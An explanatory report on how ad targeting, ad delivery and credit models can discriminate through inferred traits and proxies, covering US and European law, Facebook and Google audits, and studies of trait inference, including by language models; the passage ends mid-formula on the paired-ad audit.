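# Discrimination from inferred traits in search, advertising and credit scoring

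## How platforms and lenders sort people, and when sorting counts as discrimination

Online platforms and lenders use software to decide who sees an offer, and on what terms. The software uses data about people to predict how they will behave, and its predictions can divide them by race, sex or age even when nobody asked it to. In 2021 the campaign group Global Witness placed real job ads on Facebook in the UK and left the audience open to both sexes. Men made up 96% of the people who saw the ad for mechanics, and women made up 95% of those who saw the ad for nursery nurses. Facebook's delivery software chose these audiences by looking for the users whom each ad would interest most.

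Two European equality bodies have since ruled that the practice indirectly discriminates by sex. The Dutch body did so in February 2025, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, and the French body did so that October. Meta, which owns Facebook, rejects the French ruling, as Reuters reported in *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

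### From data to outcome

Search engines and credit scores sort people through much the same sequence of steps as Facebook's ads.

| Field | Data | Prediction | Ranking or threshold | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advertising | Pages visited, interests, location | Chance that this user responds to this ad | Ads compete for the slot on price and predicted interest | The user sees this ad or another one |
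| Search | The query, earlier users' clicks | Relevance of each page or ad | Results appear in order of score | The searcher reads some things about the subject and misses others |
| Credit | Repayment history, debts, income | Chance of default | A cut-off score, or a price that rises with risk | A loan, a dearer loan or a refusal |

A gap between groups can arise at any of these steps, and a biased prediction is only one cause. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) lists competition among advertisers as another. If many advertisers want to reach women, showing ads to women costs more, and an advertiser with a small budget ends up reaching mostly men.

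A *protected trait* is a characteristic, such as race, sex, age or religion, that the law bars as a basis for certain differences in treatment. Protected traits vary by statute. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, age, marital status and the receipt of public assistance. The Fair Housing Act does not cover age, but it does protect disabled people and families with children. Both lists come from *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, a 2026 article by NCLC, a US consumer-law centre.

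An *inferred attribute* is a characteristic that a person has not stated but that a system assigns to them based on other data. Google's advertising system, for example, labels users male, female or unknown. Some of these labels repeat a setting the user chose, while others are inferred from browsing behaviour. Advertisers use the labels to target ads, and Corpus and Koenecke used them to show that Google was delivering a US state agency's ads for small-business support disproportionately to users labelled male, although the agency wanted an even split.

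A *proxy* is a variable, or a combination of variables, that carries information about a protected trait and can stand in for it. The postcode is the textbook example. A proxy can operate without anyone choosing it, and a company may also hold the trait itself. In *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, an Anadolu Agency interview from October 2026, Berty Bannor, a lawyer with the women's rights group that brought the Dutch complaint, said Meta had acknowledged at the hearing that its algorithm uses age, interests, location and gender. Bannor said location posed a further risk because social groups cluster in neighbourhoods, and the software could steer ads for manual jobs towards some of them.

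### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law has two main theories of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating someone worse because of a protected trait. In credit, *Big Data and Discrimination* (Gillis and Spiess, 2019) describes it as directly considering a forbidden characteristic in a pricing decision. *Disparate impact* occurs when a neutral rule burdens a protected group more without sufficient justification, whether or not anyone intended it. European law makes roughly the same division between *direct* and *indirect discrimination*, though the tests differ in detail.

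A disparate impact case usually runs in three steps. Take a bank that makes no mortgage below a certain amount.

1. **A disparity.** The claimant shows that the rule falls more heavily on a protected group, say because Black applicants in the area tend to buy cheaper homes. Measuring such gaps is one use of *fairness metrics*, formulas that compare a system's decisions or errors across groups or between similar individuals.
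2. **A justification.** The bank answers that the rule meets a legitimate business need: small loans cost as much to process as large ones and earn less.
3. **A less discriminatory alternative.** The claimant can still win by showing that something else, perhaps a modest processing fee, would meet the need about as well with less harm to the group.

The Dutch case followed a related path. Global Witness's test results raised a presumption of indirect discrimination, and Meta then failed to rebut it.

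American courts developed the disparate-impact doctrine in employment cases, beginning with the Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971, and in 2015 the Supreme Court confirmed that it applies to housing. Whether it applies to credit is now in dispute, because the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed it from the main credit regulation, effective July 2026, and opponents have sued. Under the new rule, a lender still commits disparate treatment if it uses a neutral-looking criterion as a proxy in order to disadvantage a protected group.

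The hard cases involve proxies that nobody chose. *Griggs* and its successors dealt with rules that a person had written and could explain, whereas a trained model may contain thousands of small correlations that no one has examined. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) treats direct discrimination by a model as easy to recognise, because the protected feature is among the inputs and the model uses it. Anyone who can run the system can measure unequal outcomes, but the measurement does not establish their cause. Courts and defendants need to know the cause, and engineers need it to fix the problem.

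The Facebook rulings don't fit this scheme neatly. The 2017 paper's test would point to direct discrimination if gender is among the algorithm's inputs and affects who sees a job ad. The Dutch and French bodies nevertheless called the discrimination indirect, although the French body also found, according to Reuters, that the system treats users differently because of their gender. The two categories were designed for human decision-makers, and regulators are still working out how to apply them to learned models.

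### Why deleting the trait is not enough

An obvious remedy is to remove race or sex from the data. A small invented example shows why this often fails.

Suppose a town has two equally large groups, A and B, and two equally large postcodes. Group A makes up 80% of the northern postcode, and group B makes up 80% of the southern one. Suppose also that 60% of A and 15% of B buy from a certain online shop, wherever in town they live. Someone who knows only that a resident lives in the north can guess "A" and be right 80% of the time. Knowing only that a resident uses the shop works equally well, because its customers from A outnumber those from B by 4 to 1. If a resident both lives in the north and uses the shop, the odds multiply to 16 to 1, a 94% probability of belonging to A. A third clue of the same strength would raise it to 98%.

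Suppose a lender trains a model on past loans, where 10% of borrowers from A and 5% of borrowers from B defaulted, with no other relevant difference between them. A model that has the group as an input will predict exactly those rates. If the lender removes the group but keeps the postcode and shopping history, the model predicts 9.7% for northerners who use the shop and 5.5% for southerners who do not. Most of the gap remains between these two sets of borrowers, even though the data no longer includes the group. One in 17 of the shop's northern customers belongs to B and gets the higher prediction too.

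Computer scientists call this *redundant encoding*, because other variables already carry the information that the deleted one held. Prince and Schwarcz (2020) argue that a system with enough data will tend towards proxy discrimination whenever its designers withhold a predictive trait, and that removing the obvious proxies leads the model to less obvious ones. Their argument applies only when the trait has predictive power that the model cannot get more directly from other, permissible data. If unstable income explained all the defaults in the example and the lender had good records of it, a proxy for A would not improve the model's predictions.

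The evidence on how often real data behave like the example is mixed. Multiplying the odds works there only because the two clues are independent within each group. In real data they overlap, because people in the same postcode shop in similar places for similar reasons. Cheng, Gallegos and colleagues (2023), in *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings*, used the health records of about 5.2 million US patients who had reported their race. They first predicted race from names and addresses, then added over 1,000 further features, including diagnoses, allergies, vital signs and insurance plans. The added features improved the predictions little, and the predictions stayed noisy.

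This should temper the claim that more data always means more exposure, but it does not make deletion an effective remedy. The baseline in the study already contained names and addresses, which carry a good deal of information about race. A model can also reproduce a gap without identifying anyone's race with confidence. In the invented town, the postcode alone would still yield predictions of 9% in the north and 6% in the south.

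Lenders also cannot rely on intuition to identify proxies for protected traits. Cheng and colleagues cite research on Boston mortgage applications in which the traditional inputs to credit pricing predicted race better than ZIP codes did, so a rule against ZIP codes would have left the stronger proxy in place. Those inputs also have the best claim to relevance, which makes it hard for the law to decide whether to allow them. Solon Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, observes that there is no obvious point at which a variable's correlation with a protected trait becomes worrying, or at which its relevance excuses that correlation. The legal scholar Ignacio Cofone prefers altering data before training to blocking them, so that the outcomes are less unequal, but this leaves open how much alteration is right.

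### Who bears the harm

Someone who never sees a job ad loses the chance to apply without learning that the job existed. A woman cannot tell from her own Facebook feed that the ad for a mechanic was shown almost entirely to men, and a man who would have liked nursery work cannot tell that he missed an ad for it. Detecting the pattern requires counting who was shown each ad across many users.

Loan applicants learn the outcome, unlike people who are never shown an ad. US lenders must notify anyone they turn down, and the 2026 changes to the credit regulation kept that requirement. But applicants cannot see how the lender treated others with similar finances, so a disparity is almost as hard to detect from one refusal as from one ad that was never shown.

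Search advertising can also affect a person whose name someone else types into a search engine. That person need not use the service, and the one searching may be an employer or a landlord. In 2013 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed that Google's AdSense was more likely to place ads for arrest records beside names associated with Black people than beside names associated with white people. Later audits of several platforms, which Corpus and Koenecke review, have also found skewed delivery of ads for education, jobs and housing.

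### From redlining to data mining

Lenders sorted people by proxy long before they had machine learning. *Redlining* is the practice of denying credit to particular neighbourhoods on a discriminatory basis, and is named after maps that marked the areas to avoid in red. A lender who redlined did not need to ask about race, because the address served as a proxy for it. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 outlawed discrimination in home lending, and the disparate impact test entered the federal credit regulation in 1977. In *reverse redlining*, a lender seeks out the same neighbourhoods to sell loans there on unusually bad terms. NCLC now uses the term "digital redlining" for cases where a creditor preselects the online audience for its better products and steers other groups to worse ones.

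By the early 1990s, companies could sort individuals as well as districts. The communication scholar Oscar Gandy described the change in *The Panoptic Sort* (1993), whose title alludes to the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard can watch every cell. Gandy argued that companies and governments identify people, classify them and assess their worth, as employees and citizens as well as consumers. The book's examples include American Express's models of its customers and Equifax's trade in personal data. The Annenberg School for Communication, part of Gandy's own university, credits the book with drawing attention to surveillance by companies when others were writing about individual privacy, in an interview marking the second edition. Gandy was more worried about inequality. People ranked low get worse offers, do worse as a result, and so produce data that rank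 them low again.

*Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) gave the legal argument its current form. It examines hiring under Title VII, the US statute on employment discrimination, but its reasoning also applies to credit and advertising. A model trained on past decisions inherits the prejudice in them, usually without the programmers intending it. Disparate treatment, which generally requires intent, is therefore a poor fit, and victims have to rely on disparate impact. At the second step of a disparate impact case, an employer can justify a practice by showing that it predicts performance at work, and data mining is designed to find such predictors. The more accurately the model predicts performance, the stronger the defence, even if the pattern it has found results from earlier discrimination.

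Barocas and Selbst doubted that engineering could settle this, since there is often no obvious way to adjust historical data to remove past discrimination. They also saw that trying to do so would bring two ideas that had long coexisted in American law into conflict. *Anticlassification* holds that institutions should not make decisions by race or sex, while *antisubordination* holds that the law should improve the position of oppressed groups. A lender that wants to correct its model's effect on Black applicants must find out or estimate which applicants are Black, then take that into account when changing the model. That correction serves the law's purpose under antisubordination, but it may itself be discrimination under anticlassification.

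## How protected traits are inferred and used to choose an audience

An advertiser on Facebook or Google first chooses who may see an ad (*ad targeting*), and the platform then chooses which of those people do see it (*ad delivery*). Targeting is easier to investigate because anyone who opens an advertising account can see the targeting options. An advertiser who wants to exclude a group can use a label that the platform has attached to its members, which leaves the clearest evidence; an interest that is common or rare among them; or a list of people that the platform uses to find similar people, which leaves almost no evidence.

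### Labels that stand for race

In 2016 reporters at ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, bought an ad in Facebook's housing categories. They targeted people looking for a home and excluded anyone with an "affinity" for African-American, Asian-American or Hispanic people. Facebook approved the ad 15 minutes later, according to ProPublica's *Facebook lets advertisers exclude users by race*. The reporters later clarified that the ad was not for housing. The purchase therefore showed that the option existed and that Facebook approved an ad that used it, but not that landlords were using it.

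Facebook does not ask users their race, but it assigned people an "ethnic affinity" based on the pages and posts they had liked or engaged with. It told the reporters that this was not the same as race, although its menu listed the categories under "Demographics". It also gave an example of a harmless use, in which an advertiser runs an English campaign that excludes the Hispanic group and compares the results with those of a Spanish campaign. That is reasonable for most products, but the Fair Housing Act forbids any housing ad that indicates a racial preference, and an advertiser's choice to exclude three minority groups is hard to interpret any other way.

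Facebook took nearly four years to withdraw the option. In November 2016 it announced that advertisers could no longer use ethnicity to filter housing, employment or credit ads, according to *Facebook tweaks race-based ad targeting policy* (2016). It later renamed the categories "multicultural affinity". ProPublica tried again a year after the announcement, and Facebook approved every test ad within minutes, according to FlowingData's *Facebook still allowed race exclusion for housing advertisers* (2017). Facebook then removed some exclusions by race, religion and national origin, but ProPublica's *Facebook Is Letting Job Advertisers Target Only Men* found no similar change for age and sex.

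In 2020 The Markup, a technology newsroom, found a Facebook job ad from a Wisconsin health care agency recruiting personal care workers. The agency had asked Facebook to show the ad to people with "African American multicultural affinity" and to nobody over 54. Facebook's rules already barred both choices for job ads, and its spokesman would not explain how this one got through. The agency did not answer questions, so its motive is unknown. A week after the reporters got in touch, Facebook announced that it was ending the multicultural affinity categories.

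The Markup also reported that Facebook staff found bias against users in the African American category and made adjustments. Facebook then stopped further research of this kind on the grounds that the category was not supposed to represent race, although advertisers had been using it for years to reach Black audiences.

### Wrong labels and missing ones

In *Potential for Discrimination in Online Targeted Advertising*, Speicher, Ali and colleagues (2018) tested how closely such labels followed the real trait. Facebook lets an advertiser upload a list of people, identified by details such as name, phone number or email address, and matches the entries to accounts. The researchers took voters from North Carolina, whose public voter file records race, sex and age, and uploaded a random 10,000 from each group. Facebook's audience estimates then showed how many of the matched users Facebook had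 placed in the corresponding category.

| Group in the voter file | Share of all voters | Share of matched users whom Facebook put in the same group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 52.8% | 91.4% |
| Men | 45.5% | 81.5% |
| White | 70.1% | 83.8% |
| Black | 22.4% | 82.5% |
| Hispanic | 2.2% | 50.8% |
| Asian | 1.0% | 28.8% |
| Aged 18–34 | 26.2% | 80.3% |
| Aged 55 and over | 40.6% | 61.4% |

Some of these misses come from faulty matching, and some from users whose trait Facebook did not know, so the figures are not pure error rates. Even so, an advertiser who relied on the Asian American label would have missed about seven in ten of the Asian voters on this list.

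The African American label seems to have become less accurate. It covered 16% of US Facebook users in the 2018 paper, but by January 2020 it covered 87 million people, well over a third of those users and far more than the country's Black population. Brookings' *Solving the problem of racially discriminatory advertising on Facebook* reports a test from that month in which an advertiser using the label could reach 150,000 Black voters and 428,000 white voters in North Carolina each day. White voters outnumbered Black voters there by more than three to one, so if those counts cover the whole roll, the label was barely better than picking voters at random. A year later, after Facebook had removed the label, the same researcher tested "African-American Culture", an interest category that Facebook still offered. It worked much better, reaching 142,000 Black voters and 109,000 white voters.

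Labels from data brokers, the firms that collect and sell personal data, vary even more in accuracy. Corpus and Koenecke cite two studies in which brokers' demographic labels did worse than a coin flip. Speicher and colleagues cite research on Catalist, a company that works from voter files and fills in missing race from names and addresses. Its race labels matched voters' self-reported race 91% of the time. The difference may come from the source data, since Catalist starts from official records, while many brokers start from browsing and social media activity.

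People can be excluded from an ad's audience because of a trait they don't have. A user whom Facebook wrongly took for Black, for example, would not have seen the 2016 test ad. *Affinity Profiling and Discrimination by Association in Online Behavioural Advertising* argues that the law should protect such people through the concept of *discrimination by association*, which covers anyone who suffers because of an assumed link to a protected group, whether or not they belong to it. On that view, a platform could not defend itself by saying that an affinity is only a guess.

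Other people get no label. Google let advertisers choose an audience by gender, using a list of categories that included "unknown" and were all ticked by default. It had ways of stopping job, housing and credit advertisers from excluding men or women, but The Markup's *Google Has Been Allowing Advertisers to Exclude Nonbinary People* (2021) revealed that, until early 2021, they could still untick "unknown". That category covered people whose gender Google could not work out and people who had chosen "rather not say" or typed in their own gender. The reporters found two job ads on YouTube that excluded this group, from FedEx and a Californian pest control chain. Google then found in its records about 100 advertisers who had done the same with housing, credit or job ads, and promised to prevent it. It is unclear whether any of them meant to exclude nonbinary people.

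By 2026, according to Corpus and Koenecke, the platforms did not let US advertisers use demographic targeting for housing, credit or jobs. The unknown group remains a problem for other advertisers. It probably contains a larger share of nonbinary people and of people who leave few traces online, who tend to have low incomes. Google does not let an advertiser target the group on its own. A public agency that tries to be fair by buying one campaign for men and one for women will therefore leave these people out unless it adds them to one of the two.

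### Ordinary interests and uploaded lists

Removing a racial label does little if other items on the menu do the same work. To measure this, Speicher and colleagues used a *representation ratio*:

representation ratio = (share of the group that falls in the audience) ÷ (share of everyone else that falls in the audience)

If an ad's audience includes 30% of women and 10% of men, the ratio for women is 3. A ratio of 1 means women and men are equally likely to be included. The paper suggests treating a ratio above 1.25 or below 0.8 as a warning sign, by analogy with the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment law that compares the rates at which an employer selects different groups.

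Facebook then offered over 1,100 ready-made attributes for US users. For Black voters in North Carolina, the African American label had a ratio of 7.06 and the attribute "very liberal" had a ratio of 6.44. For Asian voters, the three strongest attributes were liberal politics (2.76), frequent travel (2.70) and an interest in vegetarianism (2.23). A ban on ethnic labels would have done very little to stop an advertiser from picking out either group.

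Advertisers could also find hundreds of thousands of narrower interests by typing in a search box, and the researchers collected nearly 240,000 of them. Women made up 90% of the users interested in the magazine *Marie Claire*, compared with 54% of US users overall. Users with the Hispanic label made up 98% of the audience for *Nuestro Diario*, compared with 16% overall. Facebook's suggestion tool also helped find such interests. Starting from "Fox", whose audience was 37% conservative, the researchers followed the tool's suggestions through Fox News and several talk-show hosts to "The Sean Hannity Show", whose audience was 95% conservative.

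These are the extreme cases from a very long list, and the team ran no ads, so the figures show what a determined advertiser could have done in 2018, not how often anyone did it. Some of the options are also no longer available. *When Ads Become Profiles* (Chen, Tag and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in 2022 Meta removed detailed targeting options that referred to health causes, sexual orientation, religious practices and political beliefs. Such a rule is easier to write for interests that refer to a trait directly, such as Islam, than for interests that are only associated with one, such as a magazine.

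Advertisers can avoid the targeting menu by uploading a list of people. For example, an advertiser can take a public voter file, keep only the white voters and upload their names and phone numbers. The upload does not include race, and the platform may not hold that information either, so it has little to inspect. At the time of the 2018 paper, eight US states included race in their voter files, and 18 gave free access to statewide databases of criminal records. Facebook matched between 57% and 71% of the voters on the researchers' lists to active users, enough for an ad campaign.

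### Lookalike audiences

A *lookalike audience* extends a list to other people who resemble those on it. Facebook builds one roughly as follows.

1. The advertiser supplies a *source audience*, such as its customer list or the fans of its Facebook page.
2. Facebook matches the source audience to user accounts.
3. Its software compares these users with the wider population to find what they have in common. Facebook has not published the full set of inputs, but its documentation gave demographic information and interests as examples.
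4. The software ranks all users in a chosen country by their similarity to the source audience.
5. The advertiser takes a slice from the top of the ranking. The closest 1% of US users comes to about 2.3 million people.

An audience can be selected by a protected trait without anyone naming the trait. Speicher and colleagues uploaded a list of 10,000 Black voters and examined the lookalike audience, the 2% of US users most similar to the people on the list. People labelled African American were 5.5 times as common in the source list as among US users generally, and 5.2 times as common in the lookalike audience. In the next 2%, they were 5.1 times as common. The skew weakened further down the ranking, but by then the audience had grown to some 21 million.

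When Facebook settled a group of discrimination cases in 2019, it agreed to build a restricted version of its Lookalike Audiences tool for housing, job and credit ads. The new tool, Special Ad Audiences, worked the same way but ignored age, gender, relationship status, religious views, school, political views, interests and ZIP code. Because the ordinary tool stayed available for other ads, outsiders could compare a real system with and without the sensitive inputs, which companies almost never allow.

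*Algorithms that “Don’t See Color”*, by Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues, reports a comparison of the two tools made in late 2019. The researchers built seven source lists of 10,000 New York voters, ranging from all women to all men, and gave each list to both tools. They ran the same bland ad for Google's search engine to every resulting audience. With the all-women list, the audience was 96.1% women for the ordinary tool and 91.2% women for the restricted tool, which had no access to gender. With the all-men list, the audience was over 99% men for the ordinary tool and over 95% men for the restricted one. The age makeup of the source lists carried over in much the same way, although for the oldest list the restricted tool lowered the average age by up to six years.

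Facebook does not report the race of an ad's audience, so the team measured it indirectly. They uploaded two reference lists, one of 900,000 Black voters from North Carolina and one of 900,000 white voters. They asked Facebook how much an audience would shrink if they excluded each list. The drop indicates how many people on the reference list were in the audience.

| Source list | Tool | Share of Black reference list in the audience | Share of white reference list in the audience |
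| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black voters | Ordinary | 61.0% | 16.0% |
| Black voters | Restricted | 62.3% | 12.3% |
| White voters | Ordinary | 16.9% | 42.0% |
| White voters | Restricted | 10.4% | 35.8% |

By this measure, the restricted tool was no improvement over the ordinary one, and with the Black source list it was slightly more skewed. That difference persisted when the researchers repeated the test with other random lists. The method is limited, however, because most people in these audiences were on neither reference list, and nobody outside Facebook could see their race. The Brookings tests, which used a similar method, produced much the same result in 2020 and showed only slightly less skew a year later.

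A list of 10,000 randomly chosen women is an artificial test, because they share nothing except their sex, so finding similar people more or less means finding women. People on a real customer list have other things in common, which might dilute the effect. Sapiezynski and colleagues therefore also acted as an employer looking for people like its current staff, using Facebook as the employer. They generated every possible short address ending in the company's email domain, and Facebook matched 11,000 of them to accounts. A job ad aimed at the resulting Special Ad Audience reached an audience that was 88% men, compared with 54% when the audience was built from random users. Men aged 25 to 34 made up 48%, compared with 15%. Facebook reported at the time that 63% of its employees were men, so the tool may have exaggerated the imbalance as well as copying it. The test covered only one employer,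 and the matched accounts may not be typical of its staff.

The result fits the redundant encoding described earlier. It also looks stronger than the result of the health-record study, in which a thousand extra features added little to what names and addresses already revealed about race. The two results don't directly conflict, because Facebook holds far more data about people's habits than a hospital does, and sex is probably easier to infer from habits than race is. Sapiezynski and colleagues argued that the promised fix could not work, not that Facebook had built the tool badly or broken its promise. In 2022, Meta agreed to drop Special Ad Audiences when it settled a later case with the US government.

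### Predicting traits from Likes and from ads

A lookalike tool doesn't output what it has inferred, but other research has tried to predict traits directly. In the best-known early example, in 2013, Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel trained a statistical model on the Facebook Likes of more than 58,000 volunteers. Given one Black and one white American, the model could tell which was which 95% of the time. The figure was 88% for a gay and a straight man, and 85% for a Democrat and a Republican. Choosing between two people is easier than labelling one person correctly, especially when the trait is rare, so these figures don't measure how accurately the model would label an individual. They did show that data as trivial-looking as Likes could be used to predict sensitive traits.

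That approach needed thousands of people whose traits the researchers already knew. A large language model doesn't need such a training set, because it has already learned common associations between products, habits and kinds of people. Earlier researchers had used such models to infer traits from what people write online. Chen and colleagues asked whether the ads a person sees would be enough to infer them.

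The data came from 891 Australian Facebook users who had installed a browser plug-in that recorded about 435,000 ads on their screens between 2021 and 2023. The users had also reported their traits in a questionnaire, so guesses could be checked against their answers. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash first described each ad. It then guessed the user's traits from each browsing session, with a short explanation, and combined each user's explanations into one profile.

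| Trait | Model's accuracy | Guessing at random in proportion to national figures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gender | 75% | 50% |
| Age (exact bracket) | 41% | 15% |
| Education | 45% | 27% |
| Employment | 62% | 47% |
| Party preference | 40% | 20% |
| Income (exact bracket) | 9% | 8% |

Age guesses were off by less than one bracket on average. Income guesses were close to a failure. The gender result is also less impressive than it looks, because the sample was unbalanced. Guessing the more common gender for everyone would have been right about 64% of the time. The employment result has the same weakness, since guessing the most common status for everyone would have been right 57% of the time.

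Six human judges looked at the ads from 100 single sessions and got gender right 74% of the time, about the same as the best models, GPT-5 (76%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (75%). The judges got education right 34% of the time, compared with 51% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges saw pictures while the models read prepared descriptions, so the comparison was not quite even. The automated method cost less than 0.5% as much as the human judging. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better.

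Chen and colleagues present this as a privacy threat. A browser extension that blocks ads or finds coupons already has permission to read the page, so its owner could profile users without the platform knowing. A company could also use this method to discriminate. If it had inferred people's traits this way and held their email addresses, it could upload a selected list instead of using the platform's restricted menu. The study did not test that step, but it does not look difficult.

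### What the 2019 settlement changed

In March 2019, Facebook settled five cases brought between 2016 and 2018 by civil rights groups, a union, workers and consumers, according to a joint statement published by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2019). The National Fair Housing Alliance had brought one of them because landlords and estate agents could use Facebook to hide housing ads from protected groups. The Alliance and three local organisations received $2.45 million, according to their lawyers, ECBAWM (2019).

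The larger concession was a separate route for housing, job and credit ads. Advertisers must declare these ads, and the terms in the ACLU's *Exhibit A Programmatic Relief* also provide for software to detect undeclared ones. On this route, advertisers cannot select people by age, gender or ZIP code, or exclude people by attribute, as ProPublica did in 2016. In *On the Potential for Discrimination via Composition*, Venkatadri and Mislove (2020) counted 393 ready-made attributes on this route, compared with 667 on the ordinary menu. The hundreds of thousands of narrower interests were also gone.

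However, advertisers could still upload lists of people, so the voter-file method still worked for housing ads. They could also still target people who had visited their website, choose where an ad appears, and combine attributes. An interest in electrical engineering had a representation ratio of 3.71 towards men, an interest in cars had a ratio of 2.18, and requiring both gave 12.43. If the two interests were independent among men and among women, the combined ratio would be only about 8, the product of the two.

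That pair was among the worst, and random pairs added only modest skew. But deleting the worst attributes did not solve the problem. When Venkatadri and Mislove removed the tenth of attributes that leaned most towards men and searched again, the top tenth of the most skewed remaining pairs still had ratios above 3. With those attributes removed, the typical skewed pair that favoured women reached about 570,000 of them. That is under half a percent of the women on Facebook, but more than enough for an advertiser with a few hundred dollars to spend. Venkatadri and Mislove, like Speicher's team before them, concluded that platforms should check the make-up of the final audience instead of vetting each attribute.

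The settlement also did not resolve claims against the advertisers. Charges against more than 70 employers continued, as did a class action against companies including T-Mobile and Amazon over job ads hidden from older workers, according to the ACLU of Northern California's *Facebook Agrees to Sweeping Reforms to Curb Discriminatory Ad Targeting Practices*.

On ad delivery, Facebook promised only to study its algorithms for bias. Sapiezynski and colleagues targeted two job ads at the same Special Ad Audience, which they had built from random users. Men made up 66% of those who saw the ad for artificial intelligence jobs and 28% of those who saw the ad for supermarket jobs.

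## How ad delivery skews an audience the advertiser left open

Both job ads in that test had the same target audience, so the gap between them arose in delivery. Auditors call such a gap *skew*, a difference in make-up between the people who saw an ad and a comparison group, such as everyone the advertiser targeted or the audience of another ad.

### How an ad wins a slot

Whenever an ad slot comes up on a user's screen, the platform holds an instant auction among the advertisers whose target audience includes that user. The highest bidder does not always win. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, quote Facebook's explanation that the slot goes to the ad with the highest "total value", which combines the bid, an estimated action rate and the ad's quality. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

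total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality

The bid is what the advertiser will pay for a result, such as a click. The estimated action rate is the platform's prediction of how likely a given user is to produce that result, so the bid multiplied by this rate is the payment the platform can expect. Quality is a score for the ad itself. Baumann, Sapiezynski and colleagues note in *Fairness in Online Ad Delivery* (2024) that platforms do not estimate quality user by user, so it adds the same amount for everyone. If the bid is fixed, only the action rate can make an ad worth more for one user than for another.

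Suppose an advertiser bids 10 to show a job ad with a quality score of 0.05. In the first two rows below, the platform predicts that 2% of men and 1% of women will click. In the last two, it predicts 2% for both, but other advertisers are willing to pay more to reach women.

| Cause of the skew | User | Job ad's total value | Best rival's total value | Who wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted relevance | Man | 10 × 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.25 | 0.20 | Job ad |
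| Predicted relevance | Woman | 10 × 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.15 | 0.20 | Rival |
| Competition | Man | 10 × 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.25 | 0.20 | Job ad |
| Competition | Woman | 10 × 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.25 | 0.30 | Rival |

The ad reaches only men both when the platform predicts less interest from women and when other advertisers outbid the employer for them. The employer's audience report would look the same in both cases. To reach women, the employer would have to bid more than 15 for them in the first case and more than 12.5 in the second.

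In the example, the auction magnified a gap of one percentage point in predicted clicks until it excluded women completely. Real predictions and rival bids vary from person to person, so real ads usually reach more of one group without missing the other altogether. Many advertisers set a budget and a goal, such as clicks or job applications, and the platform's software bids for them.

Factors other than the platform's predictions can also skew an ad's audience, such as who is online that day. An auditor who learns that 60% of an ad's viewers were men therefore knows very little about those predictions. Most of the work in this field has gone into ruling out the other explanations.

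### Ads for well-paid jobs and the price of reaching women

Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2015), in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, wrote a program that simulated 1,000 users, each in a browser with no history. It randomly set the gender on Google's ad settings page to "male" for half of them and "female" for the other half. The simulated users all visited the top 100 job sites, and the program then collected the ads that Google showed them on the *Times of India* website. Ads from a career-coaching service for executive jobs paying over $200,000 appeared 1,852 times in the male group and 318 times in the female group.

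These browsers differed only in the gender setting, so the gap cannot come from differences in what real men and women read, what they click on or how long they spend online. It is also very unlikely to be due to chance. But the experiment could not show who had used the setting. The coaching service might have targeted men, other advertisers might have outbid it for women, or Google's software might have predicted that men would be more interested.

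The result also comes from one advertiser in one month, May 2014. When the researchers repeated the experiment in July, the service's ads appeared 48 times, down from 2,170. All 48 went to male browsers, but there were too few for a statistically significant result. Three other versions of the experiment found no significant difference either.

In *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) investigated the cause of this skew by running a plain Facebook ad for information about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, open to all adults in 191 countries. They initially bid at most 20 cents a click, then raised the limit to as much as 60 cents in 29 countries where the ad was reaching viewers slowly. Over 20% more men than women saw the ad, and the gap was widest among people in their prime career years.

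Women who saw the ad were more likely than men to click on it, so a lack of interest among women does not explain why software designed to get clicks showed it to more men. Women were also no scarcer than men on Facebook. Lambrecht and Tucker considered whether the software had picked up local attitudes to women's work. If it had, the gap between the numbers of men and women shown the ad should have been wider in countries where fewer women study or have jobs, but World Bank data showed no such pattern.

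The remaining explanation was price. In separate data on advertising costs, women cost more to reach than men on average, and the difference was especially large in the age group where the ad had missed the most women. Lambrecht and Tucker suggest that advertisers pay more to reach women because women control much of household spending. Records from an online retailer are consistent with this, as women who clicked on its ads were more likely to buy something than men who did. Similar campaigns on three other platforms also reached more men than women.

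The economist Gary Becker expected competition to limit discrimination at work, because a firm willing to hire people whom others reject can hire them cheaply. The incentive is reversed in the ad market, where the people who miss out cost more to reach, so an advertiser saves money by not reaching them. Lambrecht and Tucker add that even if Facebook had published its code, regulators would not have foreseen the problem, because they would have found only an algorithm designed to keep advertisers' costs down.

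Price is the explanation that best fits the researchers' data, but they did not test it directly by varying the price of reaching women and measuring the change in delivery. Price also cannot fully explain the skew. If women cost more to reach, competition should push low-budget ads towards men, yet the nursery ad in Global Witness's test went almost entirely to women.

### The paired-ad audit

Ali and colleagues found a way to study competition and predicted relevance separately. In a *paired-ad audit*, the auditor runs two ads at the same time, with the same target audience and budget. If more men are online that day, or a shop is bidding heavily for women, this affects both ads. The auditor compares the audiences the two ads reached with each other, rather than with an even split, so any difference must come from how the platform treated the ads' content.

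A standard test shows whether the difference could be chance. If women make up a share p₁ of the n₁ people who saw one ad and a share p₂ of the n₂ people who saw the other, then:

z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

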